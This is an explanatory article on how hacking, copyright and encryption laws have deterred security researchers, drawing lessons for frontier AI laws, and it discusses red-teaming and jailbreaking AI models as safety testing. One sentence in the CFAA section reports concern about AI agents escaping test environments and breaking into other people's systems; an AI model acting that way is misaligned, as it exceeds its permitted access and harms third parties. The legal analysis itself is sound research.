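# Unintended consequences of fast technology legislation and lessons for frontier AI laws

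## How can a law against misuse stop safety research?

Many countries have laws to stop intruders, pirates and hostile states from misusing computers, software and encryption. These laws have also put people at legal risk for testing systems to make them safer. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. The safety of those models also depends on people trying to break them, so the new laws could create the same risk for AI safety researchers.

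Attackers and security testers often do the same things. A tester checking whether a hospital's server leaks patient records has to send it the same request a thief would, so a law that describes only the act covers both. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The person's reason for wanting access is irrelevant to guilt. The security company Rapid7 (2021) noted that this description could cover port scanning, the practice of sending messages to a machine to see which of its services answer.

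Testers differ from attackers in permission and purpose. Most hacking laws prohibit access without authorization, meaning permission from the system's owner, which independent testers often lack. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of the US federal prosecutors' manual on hacking cases, is stricter. It requires the tester to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and to use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. A reasonable argument for leaving purpose out of a criminal statute is that any intruder can claim a good one. The same manual gives the example of people who look for security holes in order to extort the owners and call it research.

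### The testing and the statutes

Red-teaming means looking for flaws in a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, as an adversary would. It is one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Another kind is a benchmark, which puts a fixed set of questions to every model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams have the advantage of being able to adapt their inputs to a particular system and search for its worst behavior, for instance by "jailbreaking" a model, or getting it past its safety restrictions. The report adds that a red team's failure to find flaws does not show that the risk is low, and that flaws are missed especially often when the team has limited access.

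People disagree about whether red teaming has to involve the developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition in which testing typically takes place in controlled environments and with the developer's collaboration, but notes that the field has no consensus on the term's scope. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for outsiders who test released systems, with or without consent. These outsiders carry most of the legal risk, since a developer's own staff and contractors work with its permission. They are also hard to replace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that thousands of people are willing to do this work, far more than the companies employ or hire, and that they have no commercial ties to the developer.

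A frontier AI law puts safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is one example. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each model they release, and report incidents. The law concerns harms that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons or a cyberattack that an AI system carries out autonomously.

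The older laws fall into three groups. Computer misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibit accessing computers without authorization. Anti-circumvention laws, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibit bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Encryption controls restrict the spread of strong encryption, mainly by limiting what people may send abroad.

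### How a statute reaches a researcher

A criminal charge is the most serious risk, because only a criminal case can end in prison, but it is uncommon. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) describes the total number of federal CFAA cases as small.

Private parties can use some of the same statutes. Anyone harmed by the access, not just the computer's owner, can sue under the CFAA if they plausibly claim at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion toward that sum, so a company may meet the threshold just by investigating a tester's access. A company can also sue for breach of contract if the tester broke its terms of service. Park and Albert write that most companies don't sue because lawsuits are expensive and look bad, but a few may sue even if they expect to lose money, to deter other researchers.

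More often the dispute ends with a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that the recipient stop and usually threatens a lawsuit. The letter has no special force, and the recipient need not answer it. It can still change the recipient's legal position, because federal prosecutors treat a person who has received and understood an unambiguous letter revoking permission as unauthorized from then on. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews in which researchers said that threats were disruptive and costly even when the legal basis was doubtful and no suit followed. As of July 2026, the *Research Threats* archive run by disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, lists 75 confirmed threats, which would not include letters that recipients kept to themselves.

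An institution can also end a project before any outsider objects. Park and Albert write that university lawyers tend to avoid risk in unsettled areas of law, even where the research is common practice and probably legal, and that many of them know little about security work. These lawyers represent the university, not the researcher. An insurer could also stop a project by declining to cover it.

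The last way a law can stop safety research is through the companies that provide AI models, and the researcher may never learn that a law was involved. A usage filter is a developer's rule or automated check that refuses requests to a model, or suspends accounts, because they look dangerous. It can block someone who is testing the model itself or using it to test something else. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) explains how a frontier AI law could lead to stricter filters. The law requires the developer to write a safety framework, which must address cyberattacks because the statute lists them. The developer then needs measures against cyberattacks, and these are likely to block testers as well as attackers because the developer cannot easily tell their requests apart. None of the ten bills regulates researchers or requires a filter, and AI companies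 were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. As disclose.io acknowledges, it is an inference that the laws will make the filters stricter.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith security research. Even if that is true, a simple model suggests that researchers' fear of the law is rational.

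Economists have long analyzed crime as a choice in which the offender sets the gain against the chance of punishment times its severity, an approach that goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. The same reasoning applies to people who mean no harm. A researcher goes ahead if

B > p × L + C

where B is the benefit she expects from the project, p is the chance of legal action, L is what that action would cost her, and C is what she pays for legal advice beforehand.

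Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher faces a 0.1% chance of a $500,000 loss and must pay $5,000 for advice. Her expected cost is $500 + $5,000, or $5,500. If the manufacturer would pay her a $3,000 reward for the project, she drops it, even if it would have saved the product's users a million dollars, because little of that million would go to her. Nobody goes to court, so the number of prosecutions alone can't be used to distinguish a harmless law from one that has scared testers away.

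Most of the $5,500 is the lawyer's fee, so cutting the chance of legal action to a tenth lowers the total only to $5,050. US export rules on encryption come close to the extreme case, where the chance of legal action is zero. Park and Albert report that the government has never enforced these rules against researchers in more than two dozen years, yet universities often have rules or advice on complying with them.

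If she skipped the lawyer, she would have to guess p. The statutes are broad and courts have decided few cases, so her guess may be far too high. If she guessed 2%, her expected loss would be $10,000. Part of what she pays a lawyer for is learning that the risk is small. Some lawyers advise researchers for free. In this example, free advice would lower the bar to $500, whereas abolishing the risk of legal action would leave it at $5,000 if she still felt she needed advice.

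This calculation leaves out threatening legal letters. A 5% chance of receiving one that costs $20,000 in fees and lost time would add $1,000, twice the expected cost of the rarer $500,000 loss. The calculation also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a $500 bill, but few people with a mortgage would consider the risk no worse than the bill. A university may be more cautious than the researcher because it shares the loss but gets less of the credit.

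The calculation is different for an attacker. Suppose he expects to make $50,000 and pays for no legal advice. Even with a 1% chance of the same $500,000 loss, ten times the researcher's chance, his expected cost is $5,000, so he goes ahead. His actual chance may be lower than the researcher's because he hides what he did. A participant in an interview study by Park and Thomas, two of the same researchers, said, "Researchers publish their results; bad actors don't" (quoted in disclose.io's *Above the Parapets*, 2026).

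The laws may well still deter attackers who stand to gain less than $50,000, and a weaker law would let some of them back in. The legal economist Louis Kaplow modeled this trade-off in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011). In his model, making liability easier to prove deters more harm but also discourages useful acts, and the best rule is very different from the one that would be best if only deterrence mattered. When people give up lawful or useful activity because they fear legal trouble, the loss is usually called a chilling effect. Its size also depends on B, which includes more than money. Many of the researchers in the interviews saw their work as a public service, and some went ahead despite the risk.

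### Four kinds of legal protection

Governments and companies have tried to reduce these burdens in four ways, which take effect at different stages of a case. An exemption excludes a type of conduct from a prohibition, sometimes only for a fixed period. A statutory defense is a ground for acquittal in a criminal law, which the accused can raise after being charged. A safe harbor is a rule or binding promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not bring liability. A legislature can enact one, and a company can promise one for its own systems. A charging policy is a prosecutor's published statement of which cases it will decline.

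| Protection | Investigation | Charge | Trial | Private suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Still possible, to check that the conduct qualifies | No offense under that statute | Complete answer under that statute | Complete answer under that statute only |
| Statutory defense | No bar | Prosecutor may foresee the defense and decline | Acquittal if it succeeds | No effect unless the statute extends it |
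| Safe harbor in a statute | Depends on wording | Can rule out a charge | Can rule out a conviction | Can rule out a suit |
| Safe harbor from a company | No bar | Does not bind prosecutors | Evidence of authorization | Stops that company only |
| Charging policy | No bar | Prosecutor should decline | Accused cannot rely on it | No effect |

An exemption protects researchers only under the statute it belongs to. The DMCA exemption for security research comes with an express warning that it is not a defense under other laws, including the CFAA, and it must be renewed every three years. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) makes a similar point about fraud statutes, which can still be used against researchers after courts and officials have narrowed the hacking and copyright laws.

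A statutory defense helps a researcher only once a court accepts it. By then she has been investigated and charged, and has probably spent far more than $5,000. Supporters of the defense can reply that having a judge or jury examine her claim of good faith guards against impostors better than taking her word for it.

How well a company's safe harbor protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues drafted a model safe harbor in which the company promises not to sue, waives the terms of service that would forbid the research, and declares the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They note that such promises cover civil but not criminal liability. The declaration should still help a defendant in a hacking case, where the charge depends on a lack of authorization, but it cannot help someone whose test makes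 a model produce images that are illegal in themselves. When they wrote, in 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so she could not be sure in advance that she was protected. A company that promises not to sue can also still suspend her account, so Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate "technical safe harbor" to protect researchers from suspension.

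Under the charging policy that the Department of Justice adopted in 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows good-faith security research. Obtaining that evidence may require an investigation. Defendants cannot enforce the policy, and the department can replace it, as it did its 2014 policy. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the policy does not affect civil suits or state hacking laws. In the worked example, even if the entire 0.1% were the risk of federal prosecution and the policy eliminated it, the researcher would save $500 out of $5,500.

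## What did the US computer fraud law do to security researchers?

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 and has widened it several times since. It is now the main federal law against hacking. For most of its history, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's rules was a federal crime, so researchers who needed to break those rules to test a site could not be sure their work was legal.

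### What the Act prohibits

The CFAA, section 1030 of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code), contains seven groups of offenses. The one that matters most to researchers applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". Courts generally apply "without authorization" to people who have no permission to use the computer. "Exceeds authorized access" applies to people who have some permission but use it to get or change information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Act doesn't define "authorization" or "access", and the basic offense requires neither harm nor a bad motive.

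A first offense of this kind carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for private financial gain or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or if the information was worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor could argue that a tester who hoped for a reward was seeking private financial gain. Intentionally damaging a computer can bring ten years, and the Act also punishes attempts. It exempts authorized investigations by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for research.

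The 1984 law mainly protected government computers and financial records. These amendments did the most to extend it:

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Introduced the phrase "exceeds authorized access"; added offenses for computer fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords |
| 1994 | Let people who suffer damage or loss sue the violator |
| 1996 | Introduced the term "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce or communication; extended the ban on obtaining information beyond financial records |
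| 2001 | Added computers abroad that affect US commerce; defined "loss" to include the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage |
| 2008 | Dropped the requirement that obtaining information involve an interstate or foreign communication; added computers that merely affect interstate commerce |

The 1996 change turned out to be the largest, because courts came to treat every computer connected to the internet as protected. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) explains that this includes most modern devices, including smart appliances and fitness trackers. Berris is a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

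The 2001 amendment also barred suits under the CFAA over the negligent design of hardware or software. If a tester finds a flaw in a company's product, the company can sue her under the CFAA for the cost of investigating her access, but customers who bought the product can't use the law to sue the company over the flaw.

### How breaking a website's rules could be a crime

In 2008, federal prosecutors in California charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, in a case unrelated to security research. According to the indictment, she and others created a profile for a fictional 16-year-old boy on the social network MySpace, used it to flirt with a 13-year-old girl, and then told her, as the boy, that the world would be better without her. The girl killed herself. MySpace's terms of service required truthful registration details, and the prosecutors conceded that Drew's access was unauthorized only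 because she or her associates had broken the terms.

The same theory could apply to a researcher. Suppose she opens an account under a false name to check whether a site leaks its users' data, and the site's terms require real names. The US District Court for the Central District of California set out the reasoning in its *Decision on Defendant's F.R.Crim.P. 29(c) Motion* (2009). Applied to her, it has four steps:

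1. The site's server is connected to the internet, so it is a protected computer.
2. She loads a page and reads it, which is enough to count as obtaining information.
3. The site's owner may decide who can use it and on what conditions. MySpace's terms told users that they were authorized to use the service only if they agreed to abide by the terms.
4. She knows the rule and breaks it, so she has intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, or gone beyond the authorization she had.

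The jury acquitted Drew of the felony charges but convicted her of the misdemeanor. Like most courts that had considered the question, the judge accepted that deliberately breaching a site's terms could make access unauthorized under the statute. But the judge concluded that reading a criminal law this way would make it unconstitutionally vague, and in August 2009 acquitted her of the misdemeanor too, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Issues Opinion Overturning Lori Drew's Conviction*.

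One reason was that ordinary people don't expect a breach of contract to be a crime. MySpace also prohibited chain letters, sharing a password and covering up banner advertisements, and its terms didn't specify which breaches would end a user's permission to use the site. If every breach did, almost anyone might be guilty, and prosecutors would have no guidelines for choosing whom to charge. A MySpace vice president testified that there was no way to tell how many of its 400 million accounts broke the terms. The court also objected that website owners would in effect define the crime, and could change the definition by posting new terms.

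The ruling gave researchers only limited protection. It came from a single trial court and relied on a doctrine about vague criminal laws. Nearly all the earlier decisions that had treated a breach of terms as a CFAA violation came from private lawsuits, where companies could still make that argument.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, four academic researchers and a journalism nonprofit challenged the theory by suing the government in June 2016, before anyone had charged them. To test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender, some of the researchers needed fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. The plaintiffs argued that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech.

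In March 2018 the court ruled that the Act prohibited the fake accounts but not most of the plaintiffs' other plans, and it let the part of the case about fake accounts continue. In March 2020 it ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. The ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, a page by the organization that brought the case, calls the 2020 ruling a victory but warns that it was "just one judge's opinion". The researchers spent almost four years finding out whether their plan was legal, and the court changed its answer on fake accounts during that time.

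### The MIT students and Aaron Swartz

The Act also delayed the publication of security research in 2008. Three undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found flaws in the fare cards of Boston's transit system and planned to present them at Defcon, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. They had advertised the talk with the phrase "free subway rides for life". According to the Digital Media Law Project, the students met the transit authority on August 5. They declined to hand over the presentation but agreed to provide a three-page summary of the flaws, and they removed the line about free rides.

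The authority sued them and MIT three days later. The CFAA makes it an offense to cause damage by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" to a computer, and the authority treated the talk as such a transmission in its complaint. On August 9 a judge temporarily prohibited the students from giving out information that would materially help others attack the fare system, and they canceled the talk. Their lawyers quoted the order when they asked the court to reconsider it in EFF's *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response* (2008).

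On August 19, after the conference was over, the court let the order end. The judge had in effect decided that the Act covers interfering with computers but not talking about how to do it, according to *Boston subway restraining order quashed* (Tyre, 2008), a mailing-list post from that day. *Court blocks subway hack showing* (Associated Press, 2008) reported a serious complaint from the authority, which claimed that the students had offered to show others how to exploit the flaws before giving it a chance to fix them. An emergency order lets a court prevent harm that it couldn't undo later, but this one stopped the students from giving their talk because of a reading of the Act that the court rejected ten days later. By December the students had settled the suit and were helping the authority to secure the system, according to news headlines collected on one defendant's page, *MBTA v. Anderson*.

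The prosecution of Aaron Swartz drew far more attention, although he was not testing security either. Swartz, a programmer and activist, used MIT's network to download millions of academic articles from JSTOR, a digital library. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2011 with wire fraud and several offenses under the CFAA, and in 2012 they raised the number of felony counts to 13. He killed himself in January 2013, before his trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

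Aaron Swartz's case showed how charges under the CFAA can accumulate. The same downloads could count as obtaining information, as fraud and as reckless damage, each with a maximum of five years in prison. Carmen Ortiz, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, said afterwards that her office would have recommended six months under a plea deal. In theory the charges allowed decades in prison, and the gap between the two sentences put great pressure on him to plead guilty. Members of Congress responded with Aaron's Law, a bill that would have removed mere breaches of terms of service from the CFAA, but it did not pass.

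### Gates up or down

By 2021, federal appeals courts had been divided for years over the meaning of "exceeds authorized access". Some held that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose was an offense, and others disagreed. The same conduct could therefore be a federal crime in Boston but not in New York.

The Supreme Court settled that dispute in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login to a law enforcement database. He used it to look up license plate information for personal profit, although his department allowed only police use. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the meaning of "so" in the phrase "entitled so to obtain". The government argued that a person is "entitled so" to obtain information only if he has a right to it in those circumstances. Van Buren argued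 that "so" means by using a computer he is authorized to access.

The Court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. Under its reading, a person can commit the offense by opening a folder that is closed to him, but not by opening a folder he is allowed to open for a bad reason. The Court called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a system or an area within it. The statute's history fits this reading, since the 1984 text explicitly covered people who used their access for unpermitted purposes and Congress removed those words in 1986.

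Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, compared the case to trespass. Someone with permission to enter land for one purpose trespasses if he enters for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently.

The decision makes it hard to prosecute researchers for using test accounts or breaking other rules about the purpose of access. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. An employee might therefore still break the law by opening a folder that a written rule bans them from under all circumstances, even if the folder has no password. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited repeatedly, had urged the Court to adopt a technical test. In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, he said the decision "doesn't answer everything"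 but "answers a lot".

Lower courts have since disagreed about when access is unauthorized. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorization, even after the owner has sent a cease-and-desist letter. According to Berris, a trial court in Utah took a broader view in 2021, holding that a jury could find access unauthorized if a person reached pages that had no password by guessing their addresses, and believed from the sensitive content that the owner had meant to protect them. Security testers guess addresses to find out whether a site has left private records exposed.

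*Van Buren* also does little for researchers who test access controls. To show that a login page is faulty, a tester may have to get past it, and if she does so without permission, she has entered a part of the system that was off limits to her.

### The 2022 charging policy

The Department of Justice addressed such cases in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. Research meets the department's definition only if the sole reason for access is to test or fix a security flaw and the results are used primarily for safety. The department took this definition from a 2021 recommendation by the head of the US Copyright Office.

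People could still dispute whether research meets these conditions. The MIT students had reported flaws to the transit authority, but they had also promised an audience free rides, so a prosecutor could have questioned whether their main purpose was to make the system safer. The researchers in *Sandvig* would not have met the definition, because discrimination is not a security flaw. A different part of the policy protects them. Prosecutors will not treat a mere breach of terms of service as a crime, and the policy's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites.

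The policy is firmer about terms of service than about security research. The department "will not" charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless computer code or configuration, and not merely a contract, separates the areas that person may enter from those they may not. Prosecutors "should decline" to charge good-faith research, which is the last item in a list of factors for them to consider. A security barrier can be evidence that a tester knew they lacked permission, even if it failed to keep the tester out.

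The policy states that it creates no enforceable right, so researchers have to rely on the department's internal checks for protection. Prosecutors must consult its computer crime section before bringing charges, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they intend to go against certain of the section's written recommendations.

Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* pointed out that it is also uncertain how much the policy changed in practice. If the department had no interest in prosecuting such research before 2022, as it maintains, the policy mainly put an existing practice in writing.

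### The case for the Act

Defenders of the CFAA can point to its use against malicious hacking. In December 2022, federal authorities arrested two New York men for conspiring with Russian hackers to break into the taxi dispatch system at John F. Kennedy Airport and charge drivers to skip the line. Both later pleaded guilty. That month, prosecutors also used the Act to charge people with breaking into Ring home devices. The FBI received about 800,000 complaints of internet crime in 2022, with potential losses of more than $10 billion, although many of the complaints concerned ordinary fraud carried out online. In *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*, the Department of Justice argued that robust enforcement would only become more important and asked Congress for "targeted updates" to the Act.

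In its charging policy, the department also gives a good reason not to excuse people who get through a weak barrier. Every successful intruder has found a barrier that failed, so a law that protected only well-secured systems would protect almost nobody.

Narrowing the Act also has drawbacks. During the argument in *Van Buren*, Justice Samuel Alito asked about a bank's fraud investigator who misuses customers' information. After the decision, an employee who is allowed to see records can sell them to a competitor without violating the CFAA. Laws on trade secrets, health privacy or wire fraud cover some of these cases, but the Congressional Research Service warned that they may not cover all.

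The Act's history gives some support to the claim that prosecutors rarely charge good-faith researchers. None of the best-known cases described here was a criminal prosecution for security testing. Drew and Swartz were charged over other conduct, the MIT students faced a civil suit, and the plaintiffs in *Sandvig* sued the government. But the transit authority's suit still stopped the students' talk, and all fifty states have their own computer crime laws.

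More recent debate has been about using the CFAA more aggressively. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and legal experts were considering whether the law could make AI companies liable when their agents escape test environments and break into other people's systems.

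## How have Britain and other European countries tried to repair their hacking laws?

European reformers have mostly tried to change their hacking statutes, whereas in the United States a Supreme Court ruling and a prosecutors' policy narrowed the law without Congress changing its central wording. Belgium and Portugal now protect people who test a system without its owner's permission, provided they follow strict rules. A German draft lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed. British ministers promised a protection in December 2025, but the version journalists described five months later would cover very few people.

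### A conviction over a charity website

Britain's Computer Misuse Act became law in June 1990, largely in response to a break-in at Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom. Its basic offense, section 1, covers anyone who knowingly seeks unauthorized access to computer material, whatever the reason. Access is unauthorized if the person neither controls access to the material nor has consent from someone who does. The maximum sentence is now two years in prison.

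NCC Group, a security company in the campaign for reform, says the Act bans unauthorized access "irrespective of intent or motive". Including "intent" overstates the ban, because someone who opens the wrong page by accident commits no offense.

Daniel Cuthbert's case shows how little a good motive helps a defendant. On December 31, 2004, Cuthbert, a security consultant in London, donated £30 through a website collecting money for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. When no confirmation appeared, he worried that he had given his card details to a fraudulent site. He edited the address in his browser to request folders higher up on the server, a common test known as directory traversal. The site was genuine, and his request set off an alarm at BT, which ran the site. In October 2005 a magistrates' court convicted him under section 1, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs, though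 the judge expressed regret at having to convict him.

Cuthbert didn't gain access to anything, but Section 1 doesn't require success. The offense is complete once a person makes a computer perform "any function" with the necessary intent and knowledge, and rejecting a request is a function. A failed attempt to gain access can therefore be a crime. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since BT was handling card payments for a major appeal and couldn't tell when the request arrived that the sender was a worried donor.

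British researchers rely heavily on prosecutors' discretion. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a report by the cybersecurity news site The Record, describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told the researcher not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. Researchers objected that nobody can build a business or get insurance on the basis of such an assurance.

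Discretion also comes late, sometimes after the police have already acted. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police almost broke down his front door and that he narrowly escaped arrest after someone mistakenly linked his work to the 2017 WannaCry attack (*UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). Reformers often cite his story, but a statutory defense would probably not have prevented the visit, because the police had the wrong suspect and would still have needed to investigate.

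### Bans on hacking tools

Security testers use much of the same software as attackers, including port scanners, password crackers and programs that exploit known flaws. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in 2001, calls on its members to criminalize making or supplying hacking tools, but says the offense should not cover tools meant for authorized testing. Britain and Germany both passed such laws, which alarmed testers.

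In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offense to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, or to obtain one for that purpose. It also covers anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in an offense. Someone who releases a free password cracker may well believe that some of the thousands of people downloading it are criminals. Guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has a substantial legitimate use, but the section contains no exception for security work. As a result, "there is no defence against being a good guy", the Earl of Erroll, a member of the House of Lords, said in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). He recalled that critics had been "deeply unhappy" with the rule but accepted it because Parliament needed some way to deal with freely available hacking tools.

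The two British offenses also reinforce each other. A researcher who downloads a tool to test a system without permission intends to commit a section 1 offense, even if her reasons are good. She may therefore have broken section 3A before she sends the system a request.

Germany's version, section 202c of the criminal code, took effect in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares certain data crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit them. Critics asked how a program could have a purpose, since thieves and administrators can use the same scanner. Some German developers took their tools offline. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a private computer user took the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

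In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because they faced no real risk of punishment, but its reading of section 202c gave them much of what they wanted. The court explained that the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the aim of committing such crimes, and if that aim is visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or marketing. A program that is merely suitable for crime doesn't qualify. Security companies sometimes need true malware for their tests, and the court found that using it with the permission of the systems' owners was not punishable either, because the companies were not preparing a crime.

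The court's reading protects people who write, share and study tools. It does much less for someone who tests a stranger's system, because section 202a of the code separately punishes getting past a security measure to reach data meant for others. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under that section. He had been solving a problem for a customer when he found a database password in software made by the company Modern Solution. He used it to connect to the database and saw that many other people's data was exposed. A higher court upheld the conviction that November.

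### From campaign to promise

In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of parliamentarians, academics and industry bodies, has lobbied since 2020 for a statutory defense. Some of its members sell services that the defense would make legally safer to provide. The campaign wants to protect vulnerability research, which is the search for flaws in systems, and threat intelligence, which can involve entering servers that criminals control, without their permission, to learn whom they are attacking.

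Under CyberUp's proposal, a court would weigh four things:

- whether the benefit of the activity outweighed the likely harm
- whether the person took proportionate steps to limit the risk
- whether the person acted in good faith
- whether the person was competent

For the last test, according to Computer Weekly, a defendant would point to qualifications and professional memberships. Broad tests like these can cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, but a researcher can't be sure beforehand how a court will weigh the tests, so she may still need a lawyer before she starts.

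Supporters in Parliament tried other wordings. A 2022 cross-party amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022), included a defense for tests to which the system's owner would have consented if they had known the circumstances and the reasons for the test. This would help testers whose findings the owner welcomes, but it would be weak protection against owners who prefer not to hear about flaws, who are also the most likely to complain to the police.

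In February 2026 the Conservative opposition proposed a review of a defense for "ethical vulnerability research", as recorded in the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The proposal defined this research mainly by how researchers handle their findings, which they would have to keep secure and share only with the people responsible for the system's security. The MIT students' conference talk on Boston's fare cards would not have met that condition.

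From 2022 to early 2026, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a defense, or at least a review of one, to five different bills. None succeeded, and sponsors withdrew several of their amendments after ministers offered assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. Labour had proposed a public interest defense while in opposition, but in January 2025 the Labour government's science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a similar amendment because it could create a loophole for cybercriminals.

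The British government changed its position on December 3, 2025, when Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a conference that it was looking at a statutory defense that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities". He said it would protect them from prosecution "as long as they meet certain safeguards", although researchers can use a statutory defense only after they have been charged.

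Later statements suggested that the defense would be narrow. At the committee debate in February, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan described it as "a limited defence" to the section 1 offense. Unless the final text goes further, a researcher protected under section 1 could still risk prosecution under section 3A. Narayan did reject confining the defense to operators of essential services, saying that this would be impractical and that the defense had to apply across the economy. The same month, a member of Parliament asked whether it would cover threat intelligence. In his written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), Jarvis made no commitment and stressed that the changes must not weaken action against criminals.

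### The proposals of May 2026

The British government announced in the King's Speech, its outline of planned laws, on May 13, 2026, that a National Security Bill would update the Computer Misuse Act. According to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the bill would also give police new powers to search people believed to be hiding evidence for suspects. Courts or other authorities could use a new Cyber Crime Risk Order to restrict people they consider a continuing threat. The government published no draft, and it was unclear whether the bill would contain a formal defense, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*.

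A week later, unnamed people who had attended government briefings told The Record what conditions officials had in mind. The government has not published these conditions and says it is still refining its proposal.

The defense would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Scanning can show that a machine runs software with a known weakness, but it usually can't show whether a patient who logs in to a hospital's website can open another patient's file by changing a number in the address, because testing that requires logging in. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside British jurisdiction, so the defense would mostly legalize work whose results are already for sale. The defense would probably not have helped Cuthbert, who was trying to reach particular folders.

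Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they couldn't check whether it was real. Scanners produce many false alarms. For example, a server may show an old version number even though its owner has already installed the repair. Without checking, a researcher can tell the owner only that there may be a problem, and owners routinely ask for proof before they act. But the rule would protect people whose data is on the server, because confirming a flaw can mean opening a patient's medical record without the patient's consent.

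Another condition is that accredited researchers do the testing in person. At security companies, senior staff normally direct junior colleagues and automated tools, and the junior colleagues would have no protection. The sources also said that the proposals did not address AI agents. If a researcher tells an agent to look for flaws and it chooses its own targets and methods, a court would have to decide whether the researcher tested the system "personally". By 2026 such agents were widely used for this work, so a narrow reading of the word would leave much of it unprotected.

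Under the last condition, the researcher would need to be a British national and hold an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body that awards chartered status in the profession. Officials reportedly said that about 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the industry. Students, hobbyists, most academics and foreign employees of British companies would gain no protection. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that tying the protection to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Under CyberUp's proposal, qualifications would also count, but as one of four considerations.

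More people might become accredited if accreditation gave them a legal defense. Police can also check a credential in minutes, whereas establishing good faith may take a trial. But the people who most need a defense have no employer to pay for accreditation or a lawyer.

### Would a broad defense help criminals?

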